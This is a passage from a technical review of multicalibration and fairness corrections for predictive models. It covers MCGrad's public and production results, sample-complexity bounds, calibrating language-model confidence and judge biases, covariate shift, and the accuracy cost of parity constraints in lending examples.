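The 11 datasets ranged from 11,079 to 3.2 million records and included all five of Hansen and colleagues' tabular datasets. The base model was always a logistic regression. Tax and colleagues measured multicalibration error both over a very large collection of automatically generated subgroups and over fewer than 15 named ones. The table shows the average reduction in this error.

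| Method | Generated subgroups | Named subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Boosted trees given the named subgroups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The gap between 56.1% and 1.4% overstates MCGrad's advantage, because the original algorithm was given only the named subgroups and was not set up to correct the others. For the named subgroups, the comparison is 54% against 36%, and MCGrad was the best method on five of the 11 datasets. Its practical advantage is that nobody has to name the subgroups, which Tax and colleagues say many engineers struggle to do. It is also faster. With 1,000 subgroups, it corrected one person's score in about 20 microseconds, compared with about 5,000 for the original algorithm.

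MCGrad also reduced the log loss (another name for cross-entropy) by 10.4% on average. Some of this gain probably comes from using a more powerful model, because boosted trees can learn interactions between features that a plain logistic regression misses. A comparison with boosted trees trained directly on the same data would show how much the correction adds.

#### Results at Meta

The production tests partly address this objection. On one of Meta's platforms, Tax and colleagues applied MCGrad to 27 models that already used boosted trees and Platt scaling. In live A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on real traffic, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling for 24 of the 27 models. The corrected versions also ranked cases better. Platt scaling normally leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so MCGrad must have used information in the features that the original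 models had not.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 models with and without MCGrad on test data. Log loss improved for 88.7% of them, by 1.39% for the median model, and overall calibration error improved for 86%. But in the worst tenth of models, calibration error rose by at least 7.6%. In a later round with 65 models, log loss improved for 80.3%, while calibration error rose by at least 26% in the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes by engineers, such as drawing training and test sets from different populations. MCGrad's check on a validation set cannot detect such a mismatch when the validation data come from the same source as the training data.

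These figures show that MCGrad often improves predictions, but they do not include errors within subgroups. The evidence that it makes predictions more accurate for particular groups of people comes from the public datasets.

### Why the two studies disagree

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict two findings by Hansen and colleagues: that isotonic regression is often competitive, and that better subgroup calibration can reduce accuracy. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the two teams tested.

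| | Hansen and colleagues | Tax and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Size of the error in the worst subgroup | Strength of the evidence in the worst subgroup |
| Subgroups | 10 to 20 named ones | Named ones and many generated ones |
| Base models | Six types on tabular data, neural networks on images and text | Logistic regression on public data, production models at Meta |
| Largest tabular dataset | About 200,000 records | 3.2 million records |
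| Algorithms | The original and the game-based family | MCGrad, the original and another boosted-tree method |

The metrics give different weight to small subgroups. In MEPS, a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of the data has about 55 people, and chance typically moves its observed rate by five percentage points. An error of 0.08 in the worst subgroup may therefore be largely noise, which no correction can remove. Multicalibration error accounts for chance, so it gives more weight to errors in large subgroups, where there is enough data to correct them.

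The amount of data matters for the same reason. MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by only 2.8% on MEPS and 4% on the 30,000 credit card records, but by 93% on a census dataset with 3.2 million records. In both studies, a correction therefore added little to logistic regression on the smallest datasets. Hansen and colleagues did not test MCGrad, so their warnings about difficult settings and lost accuracy apply to the older algorithms.

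### Many small groups

Holding back data is especially harmful when some groups have few members. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) tested whether synthetic training data could help. Mixup trains a neural network on weighted averages of two people's data, including their outcomes. Fair Mixup pairs members of a minority group with everyone else and adds a penalty for unequal treatment.

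Halevy and colleagues ran tests on 80 tasks, predicting employment and income from census records for ten American states in each of four years. They considered up to 81 groups, defined by race and disability, and up to 55 of these made up no more than 0.25% of the population. They corrected the predictions with the original multicalibration algorithm, which used 25% of the training data. The table shows the average percentage change in balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for positive and negative cases) and the average percentage reduction in the worst group's calibration error.

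| Method | Employment, all groups | Income, all groups | Employment, disabled people only | Income, disabled people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Mixup, demographic parity version | −3.4 | −3.3 | +3.8 | −10.1 |
| Mixup | +2.9 | +1.2 | −23.2 | +3.2 |
| Correction | +8.3 | +9.9 | −15.3 | −17.8 |
| Mixup and correction | +10.4 | +11.6 | −29.3 | −11.4 |

Balanced accuracy fell by no more than 1.25% on average, so nearly all of each figure reflects calibration. A result of +8.3 means the worst group's error fell by about 17%.

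Mixup and the correction together worked best when there were many groups. When disabled people were the only group, the correction made the results worse, perhaps because the network was already fairly well calibrated for this larger group and the correction added noise. Fair Mixup helped only in predicting employment for disabled people, which is close to the single-group setting it was designed for.

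These gains for neural networks on census data seem to conflict with Hansen and colleagues' results, but the groups here were much smaller than theirs. The smallest had about 30 members on average, spread over several score levels, so the worst group's error can depend on a few people.

### Corrections for language models

A language model's confidence can also be right on average but wrong for some kinds of question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that models trained mainly for English, such as LLaMA3, stayed calibrated only in English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in every language. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument about loss minimisation to this setting. It predicts that a model will be calibrated on two kinds of question at once if it can easily estimate the distribution of its own answers and tell the two kinds apart.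 Strictly, this theory covers only questions from the model's training distribution.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) proposed correcting confidence scores by topic, without changing the language model. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A second language model labelled each piece of reasoning, for instance by whether it expressed uncertainty or considered several plausible answers.

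Correcting scores by topic alone can be too coarse. For a set of answers on computer security, scores corrected by topic averaged 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were right. But only 50.0% of answers were right when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the others.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. The table gives the Brier score on new questions.

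| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Calibration without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Calibration without groups produced between 65% and 86% of the total improvement, which supports Hansen and colleagues' advice to try a simple method first. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups lowered the error by a further 4.5% to 15.0%. This extra gain comes from information in the reasoning, which the initial score did not use. Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge that a better initial score could use the reasoning directly, but that score would have to be recalibrated for each topic.

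*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applied MCGrad to language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. Such judges often favour an answer because of its position, its length, or its having been written by a related model. Each bias is a calibration error in a group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is longer. The correction used the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the difference between the two answers.

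Across five datasets, the median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position bias, 60% for length bias and 46% for related-model bias. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. The method beat standard calibration without groups in all 14 pairings of dataset and bias. Giving the correction the length groups and the other groups directly reduced the remaining length error by a further 32% on average. In MCGrad's first tests, specifying the groups had not helped.

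The correction treats human preferences as the right answer, so the corrected judge would also learn any bias toward long answers in the labels.

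## How much data the guarantees need and when they fail on new people

Developers fit a correction to one sample of people and apply it to others. A lender can choose thresholds that make two groups' true positive rates match in its records, but the rates may differ among next year's applicants. Some of the difference comes from chance in the sample, and some can come from changes in who applies.

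### Sampling error in a single group

Suppose a group's true positive rate is 80% and the lender estimates it from n people with positive outcomes. The standard error, or typical size of the error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). If the lender then sets thresholds so that two such groups have the same measured rate, their actual rates will typically differ by √2 times this standard error.

| Positives in each group | Standard error | 95% of estimates fall within | Typical gap between two matched groups | Group size if 5% are positive |
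|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 points | 18 points | 12.6 points | 400 |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 6 points | 4.0 points | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 2 points | 1.3 points | 40,000 |

Minorities are more likely to be in small cells. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, divided the Adult census records into cells of people with identical values for every feature. They found that 37% of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of white people.

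If nobody in a cell of three has a positive outcome, subtracting the mean residual lowers all three scores to 0. A Bayesian estimate that starts by treating every rate as equally likely is more cautious. It gives (K + 1) / (N + 2) for K positives among N people, which is 20% for this cell and about 1% for a cell with no positives among 100. But caution also has a drawback. O'Neill and Costello point out that models that merge small groups into larger ones predict better on average but lose what was distinctive about the small groups.

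### Why a search finds errors that are not there

Choosing four of 30 yes-or-no features and a value for each defines about 438,000 possible subgroups. Suppose each subgroup has 200 people in the sample, and everyone's score is 0.5 and correct. By chance alone, the scores would look wrong by at least ten percentage points in about 2,500 of the subgroups.

Subtracting a chance deviation of d from a subgroup's scores appears to work because it lowers the subgroup's squared error by d² in the sample, but it raises that error by d² among new people. Later rounds add to the problem, because the algorithm chooses each new subgroup using scores that already depend on the same sample.

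Using fresh data in every round, as Multiaccuracy Boost does, removes this dependence. Suppose the algorithm checks k sets of people in one round. A standard bound guarantees that all k estimates of m × d (a set's share of the population times its mean residual) are within ε of the truth, with probability 1 − δ, if the sample has

n = 2 ln(2k/δ) / ε²

people. With ε = δ = 0.05, a single set needs about 3,000 people, while the 4.4 million combinations of subgroup and score bin need about 15,000. Searching widely is therefore cheap within a round. But there may be on the order of 1/ε² rounds, each with a new sample, so the total grows as 1/ε⁴.

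An algorithm can reuse one sample if that sample gives accurate estimates for every model the algorithm could produce, a property called uniform convergence. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, apply this argument to an algorithm that makes at most T corrections. If each correction is one of k possible shifts, up or down, there are at most (2k)^T sequences of corrections. The amount of data needed depends on the logarithm of this number, T ln(2k). Since T is of order 1/ε², the amount of data needed is again of order 1/ε⁴.

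When Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reuse data, they add random noise to the estimates, as in differential privacy, so that later rounds cannot closely fit quirks of the sample.

MCGrad's validation check is a form of early stopping. Each round uses the validation set only for a yes-or-no check of whether the cross-entropy fell, so the results stay fairly reliable over a few dozen rounds. The check protects average accuracy but doesn't guarantee anything for any particular subgroup.

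### The minimum amount of data for multicalibration

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina et al., 2026) establishes how much data the best possible multicalibration algorithm needs, up to logarithmic factors. Error is the largest total for any subgroup when m × |d| is added up over all its score levels. To bring this error below ε, multicalibration needs on the order of 1/ε³ labelled examples when the number of subgroups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs only on the order of 1/ε², because giving everybody the estimated base rate achieves it.

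At ε = 0.05, that is 8,000 examples compared with 400. Halving ε multiplies the first figure by eight and the second by four. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirements grow, not how many records a lender should collect.

If the number of subgroups is fixed at k, the exponent on 1/ε is also 2. The subgroups divide the population into at most 2^k cells, and estimating the base rate in every cell takes about 2^k/ε² examples. This approach needs fewer examples only when there are very few subgroups. At ε = 0.05, four subgroups require 6,400 examples and five require 12,800, which is more than 8,000.

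#### Why fewer examples are not enough

To prove the lower bound, Collina and colleagues constructed a difficult population with about 1/ε equally common types of people, arranged in order. The true rate of positive outcomes rises from each type to the next, but each rate is shifted slightly up or down from even spacing, by an amount of order ε. The learner does not know the direction of each shift.

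Suppose a model gives several types the same score. Because the true rates rise from one type to the next, the score is too high for every type below some point and too low for every type above it. Ordinary calibration lets these errors cancel, but they don't cancel within a subgroup containing only the lower types. Collina and colleagues found a small collection of subgroups that can approximate every such cut-off. A model multicalibrated for this collection must therefore be close enough to the true rates, on average, to show which steps are high and which are low.

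Detecting a difference of ε in one type's rate takes about 1/ε² people of that type, and there are about 1/ε types. At ε = 0.05, that means 20 types with 400 people each, or 8,000 in total.

#### How the known methods reached the limit

| Method | Examples needed | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm (2018) | 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion |
| First online algorithms and the game-based family (2022–2023) | 1/ε⁴ | 160,000 |
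| A 2025 online algorithm with Collina and colleagues' conversion | 1/ε³ | 8,000 |

The first exponent is 7 partly because Collina and colleagues measure error differently from the 2018 proof. That proof covers only subgroups above a minimum size γ and requires about 1/(ε^5.5 × γ^1.5) examples. Collina and colleagues also count errors in smaller subgroups, so they set γ to about ε, which gives the exponent of 7. With a fixed minimum size, the exponent would be 5.5.

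An online algorithm takes people one at a time and scores each person before seeing the outcome, so everyone in the sample serves as fresh data. Averaging the scoring rules from every round gives a model for new people. The 2022 analysis used about 1/ε score bins and allowed the same error in each, regardless of how few people it contained. The 2025 algorithm guarantees a smaller total error in bins with fewer people. Most bins are small because they share one sample, so the tighter guarantee reduces the data needed by a factor of 1/ε.

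Averaging the rules produces random scores, so two identical applicants can receive different ones. Fixing the random draws in advance can ruin calibration, because a random mixture of models can be calibrated even when none of its models is, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, solve this problem by first estimating a confidence interval for the true rate of each common combination of features, and then keeping the scores close to it. Their fixed scores need on the order of

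1/ε³ + ln(k)/ε²

examples for k subgroups, whereas the best earlier method for fixed scores needed about 1/ε⁶. With 438,000 subgroups and ε = 0.05, the two terms are 8,000 and 5,200, so even a very large collection of subgroups does not double the requirement. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) obtains a bound of the same form for random scores when a learning algorithm searches for the subgroups.

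#### Predicting several quantities at once

A hospital planning its beds may want to predict the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. It cannot always calibrate the variance alone. If half the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two, the variance is 0 in each half but 1/4 overall, so no variance prediction can be right for both halves and for everyone. Predicting the mean as well distinguishes the two halves, because their means differ.

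Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that multicalibration for k linked quantities of this kind requires on the order of 1/ε^(k+2) examples. The count works as before, but a grid with 1/ε values for each quantity has 1/ε^k cells, and each cell needs about 1/ε² people. At ε = 0.05, the mean and variance together require 160,000 examples, and adding skewness raises this to 3.2 million.

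#### Calibrated multiaccuracy

Calibrated multiaccuracy needs far less computation than multicalibration, but until recently nobody had shown that it also needs less data. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, proved that fixed scores need at least 1/ε^2.5 examples, while the best known methods needed 1/ε³. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, showed that with a moderate number of subgroups, the requirement is of order 1/ε^2.5 for random scores and about 1/ε^2.67 for fixed ones. At ε = 0.05, that is roughly 1,800 and 2,900 examples, compared with 8,000 for multicalibration.

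Randomness helps because the algorithm has to round scores to a limited set of m values. Rounding each score up or down at random, with the right probabilities, keeps its average unchanged, so the subgroup averages aren't disturbed. If the algorithm also spaces the m values carefully, the calibration errors at neighbouring values largely cancel, and the total error falls from order 1/m to order 1/m². The saving disappears when the logarithm of the number of subgroups reaches 1/ε, or about 485 million subgroups at ε = 0.05. The method for fixed scores can take exponential time, so the smaller of the two savings is mainly of theoretical interest for now.

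### Few thresholds, but every group must be present

Threshold methods estimate only one or two numbers per group, and projection methods estimate one per constraint, so both are less prone to overfitting. For demographic parity, the bounds by Denis and colleagues and by Chzhen and colleagues shrink as 1/√N, although FairProjection's theorem implies only a slower rate of N^(−1/4).

But these methods need enough people from every group. If the smallest group is a share γ of the population, estimating its acceptance rate to within ε takes a random sample of about 1/(γε²) people. For a group that makes up 0.5% of the population and ε = 0.05, that is 80,000 people. If only a tenth of the group have positive outcomes, estimating its true positive rate to the same accuracy takes 800,000. Sampling each group separately would require far fewer people.

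The 8,000 examples for multicalibration would not protect this group either. Collina and colleagues weight each subgroup's error by its share of the population, so at ε = 0.05, every score in a group that makes up 0.5% of the population could be completely wrong without violating the guarantee. Treating the group as its own population would require 8,000 of its members, which would take a random sample of about 1.6 million people.

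Guarantees of accurate decisions depend on group size in the same way. In multi-group learning, a classifier must do nearly as well in every group as the best rule for that group. Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, explain that the excess error in a group generally shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of that group's members in the sample. They show that it can shrink about as fast as 1/N if, for each group, some available rule makes no mistakes. This condition is plausible for recognising faces but not for predicting who will repay a loan.

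### Measuring the distance from multicalibration

An auditor might also want to know how much the scores would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) proved in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that, in general, no finite sample is enough to determine this. Their example has three equally common types of people, with true rates of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + a. One subgroup contains the first two types, another contains the last two, and everyone scores 0.5.

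If a = 0, both subgroups have a true rate of 0.5 and the scores are perfectly multicalibrated. If a is slightly above zero, the second subgroup needs a slightly higher common score. But the middle type belongs to both subgroups, and changing its score breaks calibration in the first. The true rates are then the only multicalibrated scores, and the distance to them, measured as the average change in scores, is at least 0.3 instead of 0. No amount of data can rule out a tiny positive a.

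The usual audit measures each subgroup separately and takes the worst result, here about a/3. An auditor can estimate this number from a sample, but a small value does not mean that a small change would make the scores perfect.

Derhake and colleagues suggest also requiring calibration on every intersection of subgroups. The middle type then counts as a subgroup, and its score of 0.5 is clearly wrong, so the distance is about 0.3 even when a = 0. But k subgroups can divide the population into as many as 2^k cells, so this audit is practical only when there are few subgroups or most people fall into a few cells. For a lender that accepts small errors, I think the worst-subgroup measure is enough.

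### When outcomes are only partly known

Some institutions do not have an outcome for every person. A hospital may have a list of confirmed cases of a disease and many records of people whom nobody tested. Futami and Ishida show how to estimate subgroup errors from such data when the overall base rate π is known. For any set of people,

m × d = m × (average score in the set) − π × (share of all positives who are in the set).

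The first term comes from the untested records, and the share in the second term comes from the confirmed cases. In the lending example, π is 0.41, and recent immigrants make up 60 of the 820 good borrowers. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.41 × 60/820 = −0.02, the same error as the one calculated from full outcome data.

A wrong base rate can make errors appear where none exist. If the lender believed π was 0.35, group B's scores would appear too high, with m × d = 0.023, although they are right on average. The immigrants' real error would look smaller, at −0.016. The known positives must also be a random sample of all positives. A lender's records of repaid loans are not, because they cover only people it accepted.

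Two samples without outcomes can replace confirmed cases if they contain different, known shares of positives. In tests on four tabular datasets, Futami and Ishida found that estimates from either kind of data were mostly close to those from full outcome data. A third approach used only positive cases, each with an estimated probability of being positive, and was less reliable because errors in those probabilities carried over into the estimates. Corrections based on partial outcomes could improve even models trained on full data, though many of those models had little error to remove.

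### When the population changes

A larger sample does not help if the new people come from a different population. In the lending example, the equalized-odds rule accepts 25/37 of group A's high scorers, all of group B's high scorers and 3/37 of group B's low scorers. Suppose that next year 400 of group B's 1,000 applicants have high scores instead of 200, and that people with a given score repay as often as before.

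| | Group A | Group B, this year | Group B, next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 54% | 54% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 14% | 21% |

The scores are still calibrated in both groups, but the decisions no longer satisfy equalized odds. A group's true positive rate is an average over all its good borrowers, so it can change when the mix of scores among them changes.

This is a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of people changes but the chance of a positive outcome stays the same for people with the same features. Multiaccuracy gives some protection against it. Let w(x) be the number of times more common people with features x are in the new population than in the old one. Then

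average residual in the new population = E[w(x) · (f(x) − y)],

where E is the average over the old population. This is the multiaccuracy condition with w in place of a subgroup. If w never exceeds W and the class contains w/W and its negative, the average error in the new population is at most W × α.

Suppose recent immigrants grow from 5% of the lender's applicants to 20%. Then w is 4 for immigrants and 0.84 for everyone else. The original scores were right on average in the old population, but in the new one they would understate repayment by 6.3 percentage points, while the corrected scores would still be right on average. If the correction had left errors of up to α = 0.01, those errors could grow to at most 0.04.

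Michael Kim, Christoph Kern and co-authors developed this idea in 2022. They proved that averaging a multiaccurate model's scores over a new population estimates that population's rate of positive outcomes nearly as well as reweighting the old data would, as long as the class can express the weights. The developer doesn't need to know the new population in advance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration also carries over to new populations, and cites studies in which multicalibrated models matched or beat reweighting, both overall and within subgroups.

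The guarantee fails when people with the same features start to behave differently, for example when a recession makes everyone less likely to repay. *Beyond reweighting* compared results for four hypotheses across 13 panels of research participants and found that differences in the mix of features (covariate shift) did not adequately explain why results differed between panels. The study did not test fairness corrections, but it gives reason to doubt that real populations differ only in this way.

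Multiaccuracy also does not keep error rates equal between groups, so the lender would have to refit its thresholds. To refit them for demographic parity, the lender needs only the new applicants' scores and groups. Equalized odds also depends on outcomes, which may not be known for years. If the scores are still calibrated in each group, the lender can use them to estimate the new error rates, as Globus-Harris and colleagues' algorithm does, and adjust the thresholds before any of the new loans come due.

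## Accuracy lost to parity constraints

To equalise a rate between groups, a lender has to refuse some applicants it expects to repay, or accept some it expects to default. The loss of accuracy depends on how many decisions change and how clear-cut they were. Researchers disagree about whether correcting a finished model loses more accuracy than training a fair one.

### What each reversed decision costs

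Suppose the score f(x) is Bayes-optimal and the lender accepts everyone above a threshold c. If a wrong acceptance has loss c and a wrong rejection has loss 1 − c, the expected loss is c(1 − f(x)) for accepting someone and (1 − c)f(x) for rejecting them. Subtracting the first from the second gives f(x) − c, so reversing a decision increases the expected loss by |f(x) − c|, the distance between the score and the threshold.

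When all mistakes count equally, c is 0.5 and the loss in accuracy is twice this distance. Every score in the lending example is 0.3 from the threshold, so each reversal loses 0.6 correct decisions on average. Demographic parity at a 20% acceptance rate reverses 300 of the 2,000 decisions, which lowers accuracy by nine percentage points.

With finer scores, the first reversals reduce accuracy only slightly. If a group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.5 + d reverses the decision for a share d of the group, whose scores are on average d/2 above 0.5. Accuracy in the group falls by d², so moving the threshold half as far reduces accuracy by a quarter as much.

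Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out which decisions the best rule reverses. Let g(x) be the probability that someone with features x belongs to group A, and k group A's share of the population. To limit the difference in acceptance rates, the best rule accepts a person if

f(x) > c + λ(g(x) − k),

where λ depends on the permitted gap. With a positive λ, the threshold rises for people whose features suggest that they belong to group A. If the lender knows each person's group, g(x) is 1 or 0 and the rule has one threshold per group. In the lending example, λ = 0.6 gives the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 found earlier for demographic parity.

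Equal opportunity concerns only people with positive outcomes, and the adjustment then multiplies the score:

f(x) × [1 − (λ/π)(g₁(x) − k₁)] > c.

Here π is the overall base rate, g₁(x) is the probability that a person with features x and a positive outcome belongs to group A, and k₁ is group A's share of all positives.

The total loss is the average of |f(x) − c| over the population, counting only people whose decision the constraint reverses. If the rule draws lots among people exactly at the adjusted threshold, their reversals also count. Menon and Williamson also proved that, when unfairness is the difference in acceptance rates, each further step towards parity adds at least as much to this loss as the one before.

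They stress that this loss of accuracy comes from the problem itself, not from any particular technique. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) supports this by showing that training with suitable person-specific penalties for errors leads to the same best rule as adjusting thresholds afterwards. It also extends the person-specific thresholds to several group attributes at once.

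### When parity costs nothing

A constraint does not reduce accuracy if the best unconstrained rule already satisfies it. Menon and Williamson express this in terms of how closely the probability of a positive outcome aligns with the probability of belonging to a given group. The constraint has little effect if the people above the decision threshold are not mostly from one group, or if the features reveal little about group membership.

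Demographic parity can preserve accuracy even when base rates differ. Suppose half of each group scores 0.2, and the other half scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. The base rates are 55% and 40%, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts half of each group, so requiring demographic parity does not reduce accuracy. Requiring equal opportunity does, because the true positive rates at that threshold are 82% and 75%.

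The cost of parity also depends on how much money the lender loses from each kind of mistake. If the lender in the running example lost four times as much on a bad loan as it earned on a good one, its threshold would be 0.8. It would then expect to break even on every high scorer, so it could refuse 300 of them in group A without lowering its expected profit.

### A model that discards what the correction needs

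These results assume that the lender has the true probabilities. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* how badly a correction can perform when the base model does not provide them.

Their construction, in lending terms, has two new groups, C and D. Half of all applicants would repay. Group C contains 90% of the people who would repay, and group D contains 90% of those who would default. In both groups, a credit check passes 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

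| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Would repay | Most accurate model | Credit check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group C, passes the check | 37% | 97% | Accept | Accept |
| Group C, fails the check | 13% | 69% | Accept | Reject |
| Group D, passes the check | 13% | 31% | Reject | Accept |
| Group D, fails the check | 37% | 3% | Reject | Reject |

A model trained only for accuracy accepts everyone in group C and rejects everyone in group D, and is right 90% of the time. It ignores the credit check because group membership is the better predictor whenever the two disagree. A correction that uses only this model's decisions and each person's group cannot distinguish between applicants in the same group. To satisfy equalized odds, it must give everyone the same chance of a loan, which makes it right 50% of the time. The credit check alone satisfies equalized odds and is right 80% of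 the time.

The failure depends on the base model discarding the credit check. If the model had returned the true probabilities in the table, separate thresholds, such as 0.8 for C and 0.2 for D, would have reproduced the credit check exactly. Minimising squared error without restricting the model would have produced those probabilities, but minimising the number of mistakes or the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not.

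Woodworth and colleagues then show that squared error is not enough if the model is too restricted. If a linear model may use only one feature, training selects the group, and the model gives everyone in C a score of 0.9 and everyone in D a score of 0.1. The corrected model has to give everyone 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. A model that used only the credit check would have an error of 0.16. A cap on the total size of the coefficients, a common safeguard against overfitting, can have the same effect.

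The construction is extreme, since it requires one group's base rate to be above 75% and the other's below 25%. Milder versions are easy to build, but the loss of accuracy is smaller. If group membership predicted the outcome correctly for 60% of people and the credit check for 59%, correcting the model's decisions would be nine percentage points less accurate than using the check.

Woodworth and colleagues also proved a bound on this loss for yes-or-no models that do at least as well as chance. If the groups' true positive rates differ by at most α, and so do their false positive rates, the best correction raises the error rate by at most α. This holds because both groups can reach the lower of the two true positive rates together with the higher of the two false positive rates. A large loss therefore requires a large initial gap, and in the construction the gap is 100 percentage points.

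Their proposal uses both approaches. It trains a model under an approximate constraint on half the data, then corrects the remaining gap using the other half. With enough data, the result is nearly as accurate as the best fair model in the chosen class. However, they proved that finding the best fair yes-or-no model is computationally intractable in general, so practical training methods can only approximate it.

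Globus-Harris and colleagues instead require the score to be multicalibrated before post-processing it. The single-feature model gives 0.9 to everyone in C, but only 69% of those who failed the credit check would repay. An audit whose subgroup class included the people who pass the check would find this error, and correcting it would restore the information the thresholds need. Multicalibration for a class of models thus rules out Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample for that class.

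### Correcting the most accurate model

Cruz and Hardt ran the largest test of whether such failures occur on real data. They compared models by accuracy and by violation of equalized odds, measured as the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two groups. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is better on one of these measures without being worse on the other. The Pareto-optimal models form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of unfairness.

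Cruz and Hardt argue that two problems distorted earlier comparisons. Researchers usually corrected a finished model until the error rates were exactly equal, while the competing methods kept some accuracy by leaving a gap. The competing methods also often started from different base models, so a better result might only reflect better scores from the base model.

To solve the first problem, they extended Hardt and colleagues' linear programme to permit a gap of up to r. Each group then has its own point in its ROC region, and the points may differ by at most r in either direction. Allowing a small gap can also remove the need for lotteries. In one of their examples, r = 0.05 was enough for every group to have an ordinary threshold.

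#### Unprocessing

They solve the second problem with unprocessing, which undoes a fairness constraint as far as possible. It takes a model's scores, even if the model was trained to be fair, and chooses the threshold for each group that minimises errors without any constraint. The resulting accuracy measures how good the underlying scores are. Unprocessing hardly changes an ordinary model, because ordinary training tends to calibrate scores within each group, which makes the best threshold the same for every group.

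The experiment had four steps for each task:

1. Train 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each. The learning algorithms were boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Some models had no fairness method, and the others used one of two pre-processing or three in-processing methods, including the reductions method.
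2. Unprocess every model on a validation set and select the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. Correct that single model for each permitted gap, from zero up to its own gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the corrected versions with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

Cruz and Hardt evaluated 11,000 models in total on 11 tasks from six datasets. Five datasets came from the American census and had 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. They used each of these twice, once with four racial groups and once with two. The sixth dataset, the medical survey MEPS, had three groups. On every task, the corrected versions of the single selected model matched or beat all the other models at every level of unfairness, within 95% confidence intervals.

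#### How far the result reaches

Fairness methods may still be useful in training. On three of the five census datasets with four groups, a fairness method had helped to train the model that was most accurate after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt point out that such a method must have produced better scores in the first place, possibly because it used far more computation. A team that trained only ordinary models might therefore miss the best base model.

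Some of the tasks were also easy. With two racial groups, the most accurate models for predicting employment and changes of address already had gaps below one percentage point, so there was almost nothing to correct. On MEPS, the confidence intervals were wide enough that a better competitor could have gone unnoticed.

All the data were tabular. Cruz and Hardt suggest that boosted trees produce close to Bayes-optimal scores on such data, and Hardt and colleagues proved that correction is nearly optimal when scores are close to Bayes-optimal. The result may not carry over to images or text. It also assumes that the institution is allowed to use each person's group when it makes a decision.

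### Later comparisons

Despite the study, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the older view that in-processing methods typically give the best trade-off because they optimise accuracy and fairness together.

Several newer results suggest that this advantage is small or absent on tabular data. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits in-processing methods into two steps, first training an ordinary model and then fitting an adjustment using that model's predictions and the fairness constraint. The two-step versions matched the original methods almost exactly. On the Adult census data, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) found that adjusting the decisions of a plain logistic regression gave a better Pareto frontier than an in-processing algorithm designed to trace the frontier directly.

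*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a contrary result on the same Adult data. A penalty added during training reached 83.3% accuracy and equalized-odds post-processing reached 80.3%, with nearly the same error-rate gap between men and women (2.3 and 2.1 percentage points, respectively). The paper reports results only for the finished models, without unprocessing them, so readers cannot tell how much of the three-point difference comes from the correction and how much from the underlying scores.

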